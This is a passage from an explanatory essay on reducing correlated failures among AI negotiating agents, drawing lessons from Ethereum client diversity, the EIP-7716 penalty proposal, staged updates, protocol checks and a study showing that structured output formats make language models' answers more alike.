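| Rule for splitting gains | Share within a market | Prevents incompatible claims |
| Code that applies the rule | Several independent versions | A bug in one version would not reach every deal |
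| Negotiating models | Vary | Limits shared errors |
| Models that check contracts | Differ from the negotiating model | They may catch what it misses |
| Cost data and price indexes | Vary | One wrong estimate would not spoil every negotiation |

The splitting rule is the hardest layer to assign to either category, because a single rule for the whole economy would impose one idea of fairness on everyone. But agents only need to agree on a rule with the partners they meet, so a market for pumps could use the Nash solution while a market for freelance work uses a different rule.

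The code that applies the rule is a good candidate for Ethereum's approach. Three teams could each write an arbiter, and the platform would accept any price that at least two of them return. If one program gave A $60 instead of $50, the other two would outvote it, and the disagreement would reveal the error. The Holesky failure suggests checking each team's settings as well as its code, because two programs that load the same wrong number could outvote the correct one.

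### Charging for failures that happen together

Capping each model's share requires knowing the shares, and even Ethereum's client shares are hard to measure. Adrian's *Ethereum Client-Diversität* compares three measurements shown on the same website in September 2026. One gave the client Teku 99.8% of the network, another gave it 53.9%, and the third put Lighthouse first with 51.3%. The 99.8% figure came from a classifier that no longer works properly.

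A draft change to Ethereum's rules would avoid the problem by penalizing joint failures directly. dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, point out that a validator that goes offline alone currently pays the same penalty as one that goes offline with 30% of the network. Under their proposal, the main penalty for being offline would be multiplied by

1 + 765 × (the share of deposits offline above its recent average),

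up to a maximum of 256. The multiplier is about 78 when an extra 10% of deposits go offline and about 154 when an extra 20% do. Twice as many validators then each pay about twice as much, so the total penalty roughly quadruples. This is the same square law as in the break-even model, though the designers chose it to deter joint failures and did not measure the damage.

In a replay of the Prysm failure of December 2025, the proposal would have cost affected validators about 4.7 days of income, 45 times what they lose under the current rules. A validator on a less popular client would usually pay less when its client failed, so validators would have a reason to spread across clients without anyone counting clients.

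A trading platform could hold deposits from firms and charge them in the same way when their agents fail together. Firms would then bear some of the damage that a popular model does to others. But a network can detect an offline validator within minutes, whereas a firm may not discover a bad contract for months. The platform would also charge a firm whose agent failed on the same day for an unrelated reason, a problem that dapplion and colleagues acknowledge in their own scheme.

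### Limiting a common failure

Staged updates can limit the damage from a new fault. If a developer gives an update to 5% of a market's agents first and it makes all of them fail, the damage is 0.05² × C. With C = 10, this is 2.5% of a day's trade instead of ten days' worth. But a trial reveals a fault only if something triggers it during the trial. The Prysm bug was on test networks for a month without causing trouble. If the trigger occurs on one day in 100, a week's trial has only a 7% chance of finding the fault.

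Developers should therefore also make updates easy to reverse. Offchain Labs notes that the installed version of Prysm already contained a setting that avoided the bug, so users didn't have to wait for new software. Participation was back above 95% about four and a half hours after the problem began.

A platform can also check messages before delivering them. Albayaydh and Zhao tested a program that rejects messages that break the protocol, such as an offer after the deadline. It made efficiency more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 0.152 to 0.083 for the weaker model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the stronger one. Every deal would depend on this program too, so it also needs several independent versions.

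Randomized tie-breaking helps when agents are stuck or all want the same thing. If A's agent insists on the utilitarian split and B's on the egalitarian one, a coin toss between the two gives A an average of 46.67 units and B 26.67, whereas both get nothing if they fail to agree. The platform should accept only claims that follow from a recognized rule, because otherwise each side would claim the whole $100 and hope to win the toss. Ordinary code should make the draw, since language models are poor at choosing randomly. A separate draw for each negotiation also prevents one side from winning every time, as the first player did in the opera game.

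Human negotiators are the last resort, so their number limits how much of the market can safely depend on one model, much like Ethereum's one-third threshold. If they can redo a quarter of the market's deals in a day, capping each model at 25% of deals would let them cope with the failure of any one model. They could not redo every deal if the shared protocol failed, so the market would also need a simple backup procedure, such as one sealed offer from each side, and a list of which deals to handle first, with hospital supplies before office chairs.

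Teams need to practice such plans. On Holesky, Lighthouse's developers had to build some of the recovery tools during the crisis, including one that let operators tell their software to ignore the invalid block. Seri-Levi recommends regularly launching short-lived test networks that cannot finalize blocks, so that teams can rehearse.

### Whether a common protocol makes models more alike

The most serious objection to combining the two proposals is that a shared protocol may undo the diversity of the models. Negotiation software is likely to ask for offers in a structured format such as JSON, which labels each piece of data. Parikh (2026) found in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* that asking for a structured format is enough to make different models answer more alike.

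Parikh gave 44 models 31 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", and asked for the answer either as one plain word or in JSON. When the prompt was to pick a word, the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% of plain replies to 64% of JSON replies, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The models with the most unusual answers tended to change the most. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost half its measured distinctiveness. An earlier study, *The Price of Format* (2025), also found that structured chat templates reduce the variety of models' answers.

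If a protocol did the same to models' failures, it would raise ρ. Suppose it cuts q from 10% to 6% but raises ρ from 0.2 to 0.6. With five equal models and C = 10, the average loss is 12.4% with the protocol and 12.5% without it, so the whole benefit has almost disappeared. In general, if the protocol itself never fails, the rise in ρ that cancels the benefit is

(the cut in q) / [C·f(1 − f)].

This is about 0.4 when C is 10 and about 0.2 when C is 20, so the acceptable amount of extra similarity falls as the damage from a joint failure rises.

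But Parikh's prompts had no wrong answers, so the experiment measured shared preferences rather than shared mistakes. The effect may be stronger for choices with many acceptable answers, such as an opening offer, than for interpreting a clause with one correct meaning. Similar opening offers would still make the agents easier to exploit.

The choice of format may also help keep answers varied. XML, another common software format, narrowed the answers about as much as JSON did, but two simpler data formats had no reliable effect. Asking for the answer in square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that training models to use software tools causes much of the narrowing. If so, a new format might lose its advantage once developers trained their models on it.

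Agents that follow the same procedure don't always behave the same way. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction with three bidders, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. The item was worth 90 to the bidder who valued it most. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while the smaller Llama 3.1 model did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The bidder who valued the item most still won every time, so a platform that looked only at who won would have missed the difference. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a firm could change its agents' bidding in this way just by replacing the model.

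Before adopting a protocol, a market could have auditors run their tests for shared failures in both free text and the proposed format. It could also let agents reason in free text and use the structured format only for the final offer, though Parikh did not test whether this preserves variety.
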